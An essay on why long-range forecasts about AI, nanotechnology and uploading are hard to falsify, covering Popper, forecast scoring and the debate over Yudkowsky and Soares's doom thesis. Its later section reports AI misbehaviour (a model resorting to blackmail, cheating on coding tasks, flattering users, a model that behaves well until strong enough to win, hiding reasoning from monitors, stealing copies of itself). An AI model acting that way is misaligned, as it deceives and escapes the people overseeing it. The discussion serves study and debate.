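# Why long-range predictions about AI and transhumanist technologies are hard to test, and what that does to public discussion

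## What is being predicted, and what a testable forecast contains

People have predicted thinking machines since the first electronic computers. For several decades they have also predicted that engineers will copy human minds into computers and build goods one molecule at a time. These are long-range forecasts. Their horizon, the time between the forecast and the date by which somebody can judge it, is ten years or more, and mostly twenty to fifty. Whether anyone can test such a forecast depends heavily on its wording, so it helps to know what the technologies are and what the best-known forecasters wrote.

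Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go far beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, and the philosopher Max More gave it its modern sense around 1990, as a small movement formed around magazines, conferences and email lists. Someone could hold this view without expecting any of the technologies soon, but the movement supplied many of the forecasts. In a study of past AI predictions, Muehlhauser (2016) traced 18 of the 65 predictions in a collection to a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them active on such email lists. Another 23 came from interviews by the transhumanist Alexander Kruel, though his interviewees were a mixed group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The collection may exaggerate the movement's share, because the people who assembled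 it belonged to the same circles.

Human-level AI is a machine that matches people across most mental tasks. Many now call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), but neither term has an agreed definition. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, took it to mean "human-comparable cognitive performance" and found that forecasters most often place it 15 to 25 years ahead. Some forecasters meant a more capable machine. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because those activities include designing machines, it could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Human-level AI could arrive well before Good's machine, so forecasts of the two are separate predictions.

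Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed use of programmable machines to build products by placing molecules one at a time. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which contrasted it with "bulk technology", the methods from chipping flint to making silicon chips that handle atoms by the trillion. Its central device, the assembler, is a molecular machine that could build almost anything natural law allows, including copies of itself. Drexler's best evidence came from living cells. The ribosome reads instructions from RNA and builds proteins to order, so programmable molecular machines are possible in at least one form. The word "nanotechnology" now covers much more. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that carbon nanotubes, DNA origami and scanning tunnelling microscopes all count as nanotechnology, yet none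 of them allows the programmable manufacture of large objects. Progress in those fields does not show that Drexler's forecast is coming true.

Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer by scanning the brain and simulating it (whole brain emulation). Much of its appeal is that it seems to need no theory of thought. Drexler, who suggested it as a way to make AI, compared the process to a photocopier, which copies words without reading them. In his proposal, researchers would use molecular machines to study the brain cell by cell, build artificial neurons that behave like the real ones, and connect them in the same pattern. Many transhumanists also hope that a particular person would survive the copying, which adds a question about personal identity to the engineering.

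### What the forecasters wrote

Several famous forecasts circulate in shortened forms that change their meaning. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a machine and a person and has to decide which is which. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. People often reduce this to "a machine will pass the Turing test by 2000", which leaves out how modest the threshold is. The machine has to fool the interrogator only about three times in ten. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them, which is much harder to check.

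Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates this line, his best known, to 1965, but Muehlhauser, who went back to the original sources for many such quotations, dates it to 1960. The later year probably comes from a 1965 book in which Simon reprinted the essay. The prediction was therefore due in 1980, not 1985. In the surrounding passage, which matters more than the date, Simon was applying the economic doctrine of comparative advantage. He expected machines to take the tasks at which they were relatively most productive, and people to keep jobs that call for flexible handling of rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. Even so, the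 quoted line is a sweeping claim about what machines would be technically able to do, and by 1980 it was plainly false.

The phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" in the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) rests on a calculation about hardware, though some people credit Moravec with predicting human-level AI by 2028 because of it. Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs that do a similar job, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and arrived at 10 trillion operations per second. If computing kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The popular reading has some basis, because the book also predicts that robots will reason far better than people within half a century. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) misremembered the 1988 figure as a $10,000 computer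 by about 2020 or 2030.

Drexler is the hardest of the group to link to a specific date. *Engines of Creation* argues that engineers cannot accurately predict when a technology will arrive, yet MIT Technology Review attributed to Drexler a forecast of assemblers within "a few decades". According to the Foresight Institute, founded in 1986 on Drexler's vision, the clearest statement of its first decade was planning advice from 1994. People counting on the benefits should plan on twenty years, and people worried about a competitor getting there first should plan on ten. Both figures are cautious assumptions for different purposes, not Drexler's estimates of the most likely date.

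The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions need the least correction to be testable. He gave dates for many of them, and other people have since scored them. Armstrong and Sotala quote his line about 2029 as an example of a prediction already stated in a form that can be checked.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Wording from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | Computers will hold an average interrogator to at most 70 per cent correct identifications after five minutes | About 2000 | Turing |
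| 1960 | Simon | Machines will be capable of any work "that a man can do" | 1980 | Muehlhauser |
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" | End of the twentieth century | Good |
| 1986 | Drexler | Assemblers will make products one atom at a time | "A few decades" | MIT Technology Review |
| 1988 | Moravec | If the trend holds, a $1,000 computer will have the computing power of a brain | 2030 | *Mind Children* |
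| By 2012 | Kurzweil | "a computer will pass the Turing test" | 2029 | Armstrong and Sotala |

### Event, date, probability, resolution criterion

A forecast that a stranger can check years later states an event, a deadline, the probability that the event will happen by then, and a resolution criterion, which is the rule for deciding whether the forecast came true.

None of the six forecasts in the table has all four. Turing's comes close, but his 70 per cent measures how well the machine plays, and he gave no probability that such machines would exist by 2000. Good offered a rough probability but no way to establish that a machine surpasses people at everything. Early surveys also lacked probabilities. In 1972 researchers asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27 per cent answered within 20 years, 32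 per cent between 20 and 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. Apparently nobody asked them how confident they were, so confident answers and guesses count the same.

Supplying the missing parts takes some work. Drexler's chapter on AI contains the sentence "But genuine AI will arrive." The first thing to replace is "genuine AI". Drexler complained that most systems then going by the name "do not think or learn", and looked forward to software that would create new designs without human help. A fair substitute, then, is a computer program that designs machine parts as well as a practising engineer does. Next comes a date, say 31 December 2011, twenty-five years after the book, and then a probability, say 0.7. (Both numbers are invented for the example.) It remains to settle who decides what "as well as" means, and what happens if nobody ever holds the test. The finished forecast might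 read:

> There is a 70 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2011, a computer program will match practising engineers at designing machine parts. In the test, the program and ten licensed mechanical engineers work separately on the same twenty written briefs. A panel of three other engineers then judges the designs without knowing whose they are. The forecast comes true if the panel approves at least as many of the program's designs as of the median engineer's. If nobody has run such a test by that date, the forecast counts as false.

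This version is duller than the original and covers less than Drexler meant. Armstrong and Sotala accept those drawbacks. They advise looking for the most reasonable checkable version of a claim, without weakening arguments one likes or inflating those one dislikes, and they allow that the claim's author may reject the result. Drexler might have rejected this one, since he wrote that genuine AI would require new science and that this placed it "beyond firm projection". That is a decent reason for leaving out a date, but it gives readers a confident "will" with no point at which to check it.

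### Scoring a forecast

Once a forecast has a probability and a clear outcome, anyone can score it. The usual rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

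Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Giving every event a probability of 0.5 always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful score to beat.

Squaring the error also means that forecasters can't improve their expected score by overstating their confidence. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 0.7 chance. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Whatever probability the forecaster believes, reporting it honestly gives the best expected score.

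Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 0.9 to ten events and nine of them occur, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated at that level and has a Brier score of 0.09. If only five occur, the forecaster was badly overconfident and scores 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 throughout. Good calibration does not guarantee a useful forecast, though. A person who gives 0.5 to ten events, five of which happen, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which five will happen.

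Both measures work best on many forecasts, but a person who predicts thirty years ahead may live to see only a few outcomes. The old forecasts also lack the exact probabilities needed for scoring. Good's "more probable than not" could mean anything above 0.5, and since no ultraintelligent machine existed by the end of the century, his Brier score is between 0.25 and 1. Simon gave no probability. Treating his flat assertion as certainty gives him a 1, the worst possible score, which may be too harsh, since he might have said 0.8 if asked.

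### AI in December 2026

For decades these details made little difference to forecasts of human-level AI, because no machine came close under any definition. Now the exact wording of an old forecast can decide whether it came true, because whether present systems already count as human-level AI depends on the definition. By December 2026 the strongest AI models work as agents, carrying out long computer tasks by themselves, and they often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also settled well-known open questions in mathematics. The Decoder reported in May 2026, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and over a billion people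 use it. The dates that Turing, Simon and Good forecast have passed, Kurzweil's is three years away and Moravec's is four. The other two technologies have not made comparable progress. Nobody has uploaded a human mind or built Drexler's assembler.

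## Which statements about the future can be refuted

Nobody has built Drexler's assembler, but that does not refute the claim that somebody will, because it could still be built later. The philosopher Karl Popper explained why waiting cannot refute such a claim in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, the English edition of a 1934 book), which proposed falsifiability as the line between science and other kinds of claim. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false, and Popper showed how much this depends on the claim's logical form.

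One of Popper's examples is "There are white ravens". A single white raven would prove it, but no number of black ones could disprove it, because nobody can search the whole world at all times. A single white raven would also refute "All ravens are black", which no observation can prove. Popper called both statements "unilaterally decidable", meaning that observation can settle each of them in only one direction. Laws of nature resemble the claim about all ravens, and he compared them to prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, rules out perpetual motion machines, so one working machine would refute it.

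"Human-level AI will exist some day" and Drexler's "But genuine AI will arrive" have the same form as the claim about white ravens, except that the search for an instance extends into the future. A rival standard, verifiability, would count such sentences as scientific, since one instance would confirm them. Popper rejected that standard partly because it would also count "unicorns exist" as scientific, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains.

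Adding a deadline to a prediction makes it possible to refute, because only the period before the deadline has to be checked. On 1 January 2046, anyone can check whether human-level AI arrived by the end of 2045, provided people agree on what counts as human-level.

| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| X will exist some day | One X, at any time | Nothing |
| X will exist by the end of 2045 | One X by then | No X by then |
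| X will never exist | Nothing | One X, at any time |
| X will not exist before 2043 | No X before 2043 | One X before 2043 |

Enthusiasts tend to make the claims in the top half of the table and sceptics those in the bottom half. Without a date, an enthusiast's prediction can be confirmed but never refuted, and the reverse is true of a sceptic's claim that something will never happen. Adding dates makes both kinds of claim testable, but at different times. A prediction that a technology will arrive "by 2045" can be confirmed early but refuted only at the deadline, while a prediction that it will arrive "not before 2043" can be refuted early but confirmed only at the deadline. A tally taken before the deadlines therefore favours enthusiasts, because it can include correct predictions from them and failed ones from sceptics, but not the reverse.

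If something predicted to happen by 2045 has not happened by then, the forecaster can also drop the date and keep the claim that it will happen some day. Although the dated prediction implies the undated one, the missed deadline refutes only the dated prediction, and the undated claim is as safe from refutation as before.

### A sceptical forecast with a date

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes an unusually testable sceptical claim. The paper was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, which defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must already be at work on a large scale by 2043.

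"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" divides the arrival of transformative AGI into ten steps, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiplies the estimates to get 0.4 per cent. Five steps are technical: inventing the algorithms (60 per cent), getting machines to learn faster than people do (40), bringing the running cost below $25 an hour (16), building cheap and capable robots (60), and scaling up the production of chips and power (46). The other five are avoiding disruption from regulation (70), delay caused by AI itself (90), war (70), pandemics (90) and severe economic depression (95).

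Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always give a small number, though they deny having overlooked other routes to transformative AGI. Even if their arithmetic is flawed, their forecast has an event, a deadline, a probability and a fairly strict criterion. None of the famous forecasts from Turing to Kurzweil had all four. If transformative AGI arrived in 2035, everyone could see at once that the forecast had done badly.

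The strict criterion does help the sceptics. Self-driving vehicles that automated every driving job would not meet it on their own, and neither would language models that read and write as well as people. AI's rapid progress up to December 2026 is therefore relevant to several of the steps but does not settle whether the forecast is correct.

### Four meanings of "unfalsifiable"

People mean different things when they call a forecast "unfalsifiable". Sometimes they mean that it is untestable in principle, because no possible observation would count against it. An undated claim that something will exist is untestable in this sense. Vague wording has the same effect. Popper (1957), in *Science*, observed that soothsayers predict things so loosely that their predictions can hardly fail. He made a similar complaint about the psychology of Freud and Adler, since either theory could explain a man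 who pushes a child into the water to drown it just as easily as a man who dies trying to save the child.

Often a forecast cannot be tested yet because its date has not arrived. This is true of Kurzweil's prediction for 2029, Moravec's for 2030 and the 0.4 per cent estimate for 2043. Nothing is wrong with their logic, but a government that must set policy this year gets no more help from them than from an untestable claim.

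Other forecasts are uncheckable in practice because nobody can make the observation that would settle them, or nobody does. A company might build human-level AI in secret, or the deadline might pass without anyone running the test that the forecast named. Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to record it.

Finally, a forecast may be refuted but still defended. Popper thought this had happened to Marxism. In his view its early predictions about the coming revolution were testable and turned out false, and Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed. The original prediction was sound in form, and the fault lay in how people treated it afterwards. (The philosopher Imre Lakatos later argued that scientists may reasonably protect a theory for a while.)

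The remedy depends on the critic's complaint. Adding a date makes an undated claim testable, but it doesn't help when a forecast's supporters ignore dates.

### Why an untestable claim may still be true

Popper did not offer falsifiability as a test of truth. He accepted that scientists are frequently wrong and that a pseudo-science can be right by accident, and he thought much of what Freud and Adler said was important. "Human-level AI will exist some day" may well be true, but it cannot be refuted because it sets no deadline.

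An existence claim can also become more testable by being part of a larger theory. Popper gave the example of hafnium, element 72. The bare statement that such an element exists gave chemists very little idea where to look, and their searches failed. Then Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, which helped others find it. In a later footnote, Popper stressed that only an *isolated* existence claim is never falsifiable. By the same reasoning, "somebody will build an assembler" becomes more testable if it comes with a theory of what simpler molecular machines should be able to do first.

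People who reason with probabilities usually go further than Popper and say that evidence supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. By that standard, recent AI progress supports the undated claim about human-level AI. Fifty years without progress would have counted against the claim without refuting it. An observation can raise a claim's probability only if its absence would have lowered it.

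A claim that fits every observation equally well gets no support from any of them. Popper recalled telling Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler, who had not seen the child, easily explained the case and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case the experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold, meaning that the earlier cases might have been no better as evidence than this one. It is therefore useful to ask the defender of an undated forecast what would make it less likely. If nothing would, favorable news does not support the forecast either.

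### What an outcome tells us about a probability

Most careful forecasters give probabilities, which cannot be strictly refuted even when they have dates, as Popper recognised, because an event with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happens. The outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly it does so. This is the probability that one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave to it.

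Suppose A gives human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by some date and B gives it 10 per cent. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours A's view by 5 to 1 (0.5 / 0.1), but if it doesn't, the evidence favours B's by only 1.8 to 1 (0.9 / 0.5). A reader who began with even odds between the two views should move to 83 per cent for A's in the first case, but only to 64 per cent for B's in the second. It would take three independent missed dates to outweigh one arrival (1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 is about 5.8), and forecasts about the same technology are seldom independent.

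Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of transformative AGI arriving by a set date at 0.4 per cent, in a contest whose judges had published estimates between about 10 and 45 per cent. If it arrives by then, the outcome will favour the judges' estimates by a factor of between 25 and 112. If it does not, the outcome will favour the sceptics' estimate by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.8. The sceptics will have been right in the ordinary sense, but the outcome will be only weak evidence that 0.4 per cent was a better estimate than 10.

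The imbalance grows as the probabilities shrink. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 0.1 per cent, its failure to happen favours the lower estimate by 1.009 to 1. About 255 independent cases would have to pass without a catastrophe before the evidence reached 10 to 1. A forecaster can make the prediction somewhat easier to test by stating a hazard rate, the chance of the event in each year, because each year without the event then adds a little evidence.

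Low estimates can still be reasonable, but one uneventful deadline gives sceptics little credit, so they mostly have to earn it from many forecasts or from the quality of their reasons. A forecaster who gives a probability close to 0 or 100 per cent also risks being refuted by a single outcome. The nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Cournot proposed treating very unlikely events as impossible. By that rule, the arrival of transformative AGI before 2043 would refute the 0.4 per cent estimate, whereas no single outcome could refute a forecast of 50 per cent.

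### How to make falsifiable predictions without knowing anything

A forecast can have a date, a criterion and a real chance of failing even if its author knows nothing about the subject. In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) modelled a tester who hires a possible expert to produce a theory and bases the payment on how it performs. They proved that if the expert behaves strategically, requiring the theory to be falsifiable does not separate those who know something from those who don't.

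An example from the earlier working-paper version of Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) illustrates the idea. Somebody will draw one ball from an urn that holds balls of up to *n* colours. Alice, the tester, does not know the mixture and wants to buy that information from Bob, who may or may not have looked inside. Following Popper, she requires Bob to declare at least one colour impossible. Bob gets a reward *u* for his theory and pays a fine *d* if the ball is a colour he ruled out.

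Suppose there are ten colours, the reward is 1 and the fine is 8. If Bob knows nothing about the urn and rules out red, the worst case is a red ball, which leaves him with 1 − 8 = −7, so a cautious person would refuse. But Bob can pick the colour to rule out at random, giving each a one in ten chance. Then, whatever colour is drawn from the urn, the chance that he ruled it out is one in ten. His expected payoff is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, so he accepts despite his ignorance.

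Alice could raise the fine, but that would deter honest experts too. Suppose Bob has looked inside and seen all ten colours in equal numbers. The contract still forces him to call one of them impossible, so he has the same one-in-ten chance of being fined as if he had guessed, and he would refuse if the fine were more than ten times the reward. In general, with a reward *u*, a fine *d* and *n* colours, his expected payoff is *u* − *d*/*n* in both cases. Making Bob rule out several colours does not help Alice either.

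Even unlimited data is unlikely to expose Bob. Olszewski and Sandroni let Alice watch for ever, and require that after any run of events Bob's theory still rules out some possible continuation. If every day has one of two outcomes, 0 or 1, Bob can divide the future into blocks of 10 days, 11 days, 12 days and so on, and for each block pick one sequence at random and declare it impossible. The chance that the first block matches its forbidden sequence is 1 in 1,024, and the chance halves with each later block. These chances add up to 1 in 512, so although any block could refute Bob's theory, the chance that one ever does is below 0.2 per cent, whatever happens in the world. If Alice sets a heavier fine, Bob can start with longer blocks to make refutation even less likely.

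Several of the assumptions make Bob's task harder, so the result also holds without them. He knows nothing, he judges every option by the worst data that could turn up, and the fine has no upper limit. Other assumptions help him. Alice has no opinion about which theories are plausible. She pays for any theory that rules something out, and fines Bob only if something he called impossible occurs. Bob picks his theory before the data come in, and Alice cannot see that he used a lottery.

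With different terms, Olszewski and Sandroni found a contract that informed forecasters accept and ignorant ones refuse. It uses Popper's example of swans. Bob announces a theory about the colours of the swans that people will see. Alice uses it to calculate a number *m* so large that a run of at least *m* white swans, followed by one of another colour, should almost never happen. She pays Bob a small sum at once and fines him if such a run occurs. An informed Bob accepts because he knows the risk is small. An ignorant Bob who judges the contract by its worst case refuses, because however he picks a theory at random, some run is long enough to trigger the fine for most of the theories he could pick. The fine depends on an event that the theory makes very unlikely, whereas Popper's criterion requires an event that the theory rules out. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that this simple test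 can fail an ignorant forecaster only when such a run occurs.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) defend Popper's criterion in a different way. They argue that falsifiability can identify worthless theories if the informed expert can acquire more information. *Claim Validation* (2014) shows that experts who may always doubt a general claim, however good the evidence for it, can strategically avoid rejection. If the rules oblige them to accept that a claim with enough evidence is probably true, a tester can reject them. A sceptic who answers every advance in AI with "that proves nothing yet" is protected from rejection in the same way as Bob with his lottery.

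Real audiences are better placed than Alice, since they have some idea of which predictions are bold. Popper wanted theories to take risks as well as be falsifiable. He was impressed that Einstein's theory implied the sun's gravity would shift the apparent positions of stars during an eclipse, which nobody unfamiliar with the theory would have expected. A long-range forecast can be judged in a similar way, by comparing it with what a sensible person with no special knowledge would have said. "Nobody will upload a human mind before 2030" is falsifiable, but getting it right will show very little because such a person would probably have said the same.

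### Predictions that begin with "if"

Popper also distinguished scientific prediction from prophecy. Ordinary scientific predictions are conditional, such as "if you heat the water enough, it will boil". Prophecies are unconditional, and he thought science could support long-range ones only about isolated, stable and repetitive systems such as the planets. Human history is not isolated, stable or repetitive, and it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, which according to Popper nobody can predict scientifically. Herbert Marcuse's *Historical Laws* summarises this argument and finds it premature to conclude that theories of history have collapsed. Forecasts of technology seem especially exposed to Popper's argument, since an invention is new knowledge. But the argument is about whether a prophecy has good grounds, and a prophecy with a date can be refuted even if it has none.

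In a preface that *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, Popper accepted that people can test social theories by predicting what will happen "under certain conditions". Such a prediction applies only when its condition holds. This matters little for a prediction about heating a kettle, because anyone can heat another one, but it is a serious limitation when the condition has never occurred and may occur only once.

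The best-known example today is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional prediction, in which "it" is an artificial superintelligence, a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. The full thesis, which Kraus (2025) quotes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, limits the prediction to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with roughly the present understanding of AI.

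If nobody builds a superintelligence in this way, the thesis remains untested. If somebody does and people survive, the thesis is false. If somebody does and everyone dies, the thesis is true, but nobody is left to confirm it. Its logical form therefore resembles that of "All ravens are black", which observers could refute but never prove.

In practice, defenders could explain away a peaceful outcome by saying that the machine was not really a superintelligence, or that its builders had used better techniques. The thesis also sets no time limit for the deaths, so they could say that the machine was still waiting to act. A deadline, as in "Everyone will die within ten years", would rule out that last explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares separately claim that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", which nothing could refute because it is an existence claim with no date.

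*Not Even Wrong*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, points out that no outcome would show a 30 per cent estimate of catastrophe to be mistaken, because the estimate allows for both catastrophe and its absence. The essay concludes that no observation could settle a disagreement between two such estimates, but this goes too far, because an outcome can be more likely under one estimate than under the other. Very confident predictions of doom are among the easiest to discredit if they turn out wrong. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying at the hands of AI. The Cosmos Institute gives 14 per cent as the average estimate among surveyed AI researchers. The questions were not identical, so the comparison is only an illustration, but if Roose dies of old age, the likelihood ratio favours the lower figure by 0.86 / 0.005,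 or 172 to 1.

### The dispute over "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Two months or so after the book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attacked it for being untestable. They are co-founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say that its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the matter. Their objection has roughly these premises:

1. The book's prediction concerns what present training methods lead to, so evidence from present AI systems ought to bear on it.
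2. A prediction about superintelligence is credible only if it follows from a theory that has evidence behind it.
3. A theory with testable consequences for future superintelligence, but none for earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable".
4. Yudkowsky and Soares have no good evidence from earlier systems, and they explain away the evidence against them.
5. Their excuse is that engineers will get only one try at making superintelligence safe. This requires a sharp break between weak and powerful AI, and there is no reason to expect one.

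Barnett and colleagues want predictions about the AI systems that people can study now. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for proof that a murderous superintelligence already exists. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour in existing systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail, one that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They take these as signs that AI systems develop alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours.

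In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour by AI models as weak evidence, because companies train their models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss anyone's behaviour in this way. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but they argue that this idea is not worth taking seriously without some specific sign of malice. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models or how easy it would be to make them behave well, and have always found the new evidence compatible with their views.

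Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory would lead one to expect murderous plots, yet people rarely find any among millions of daily conversations. They also argue that the theory is untestable. But if the friendly conversations count against the theory, it is testable to that extent, and the proper charge is that its defenders refuse to accept the result. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret old claims or made them too vague to begin with, and say that it makes no difference. It does matter for judging the theory, because we can learn nothing from the evidence about claims that were always vague, whereas clear claims that their defenders have since changed have already failed a test.

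The main reply is that the argument concerns a *first critical attempt*. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap but need them to work after it. S.K., who annotated the essay line by line on the forum LessWrong, adds that no known model could take over the world or survive without people. Such a model would gain nothing by trying, so its good behaviour is a weak test of those methods.

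Likelihood ratios show how far this reply succeeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of safety tests if it is easy to give AI the goals its makers intend, and in 10 per cent if it is hard. One case of misbehaviour then favours "hard" by 2 to 1, while one clean test favours "easy" by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore justify giving bad behaviour more weight than good, but thirteen independent clean tests together outweigh one case of misbehaviour. To discount the clean tests entirely, one has to claim that weak AI systems behave well equally often whichever view is right. They would then also misbehave equally often, and the six examples in the book would not be evidence for "hard".

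The main disagreement seems to be about the gap between AI that people can safely test and AI that they can't. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some situations but not in others. They compare it to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot conquer the world. During that period engineers could find and correct faults, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI people can safely test operates "under a different regime", and that relying on such tests is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus finds that they never make clear why the two regimes should be so sharply separated.

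Gradual progress would give engineers more chances to learn, but that alone would not show that the lessons apply to a machine that behaves well only until it is strong enough to win. Both sides argue this point from analogy, and neither has much evidence about such machines.

Another reply is that people can test the premises even if they cannot test the conclusion. Kraus divides the case into three questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. S.K. goes through the book by chapter and finds distinct premises, such as that an AI's real goals correlate at best with what its training rewarded, not with what its makers wanted. As evidence, S.K. cites a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, against OpenAI's written rules for its models. Researchers can examine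 this premise today, and they can also test whether a model hides its reasoning from monitors or can steal a copy of itself.

The Cosmos Institute rejects overall probabilities of doom but recommends this sort of work, such as predicting which training methods will produce deception. It also warns that nobody has a model for combining the results into a probability of extinction. The premise about the gap is the hardest to test because it is the claim that results from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. Tests of the other premises could still refute the argument, but they could not establish it on their own.

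When a reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands to see the behaviour first. But a logical argument establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true, and premises about what training does to a machine need evidence.

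Defenders can also correctly point out that if the thesis came true, no one would survive to confirm it, so critics cannot reasonably demand a confirmed case. But this does not support the thesis, because it is true of every prediction of human extinction, including implausible ones.

Barnett and colleagues are right that the book's thesis should come with advance predictions about the next generations of AI and a statement of what evidence would count against it. The thesis is mostly uncheckable in practice, because the decisive test has not happened and nobody could safely run it, but they have not shown that it is unfalsifiable in principle.

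### Warnings that prevent what they foretell

Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent the event that would test their prediction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus describes their proposal for an international treaty that would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. If governments signed and enforced such a treaty, nobody would build superintelligence and the prediction would stay untested. Critics could still call the warning a false alarm, even though it had achieved its purpose.

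An unconditional warning can turn out to be false because people acted on it. If someone says "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040" and thereby persuades governments to prevent one, the prediction is false, just as it would be if the danger had never existed. The absence of a catastrophe does not show which of these happened. To tell them apart, people need evidence of whether the machines were heading towards the dangerous behaviour and whether the precautions stopped it.

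Forecasts can also help to bring about what they describe. The epigraph to Popper's lecture, from the novelist Anthony Trollope, describes a Mr Turnbull who had predicted evil consequences and was now doing his best to make them happen. An optimistic forecast may similarly improve a technology's chances by attracting investors and engineers to it.

A forecaster can include such reactions in the estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave regulation a 30 per cent chance of derailing transformative AGI, and delays caused by AI a further 10 per cent. They also considered that an expensive superintelligent AI might warn people to slow down. Leaving out regulation and AI-caused delays raises their estimate only from 0.4 to about 0.6 per cent, so their scepticism does not depend on anyone heeding a warning.

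A warning is clearer as two conditional forecasts, for example a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2040 if governments do nothing and a 5 per cent chance if they sign a treaty. Once the deadline passes, people can score only the forecast whose condition came true, but the value of the treaty depends on the difference between the two probabilities.

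## Dates that are open or keep moving

A deadline makes a prediction refutable only if readers can tell when it has passed. "Human-level AI within decades" has no clear deadline, because after thirty years its author can still say that "decades" could mean fifty. The philosopher David Chalmers predicted only that AGI would arrive within this century, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). That forecast has a clear deadline, 31 December 2100, but few of its first readers will be alive to check it.

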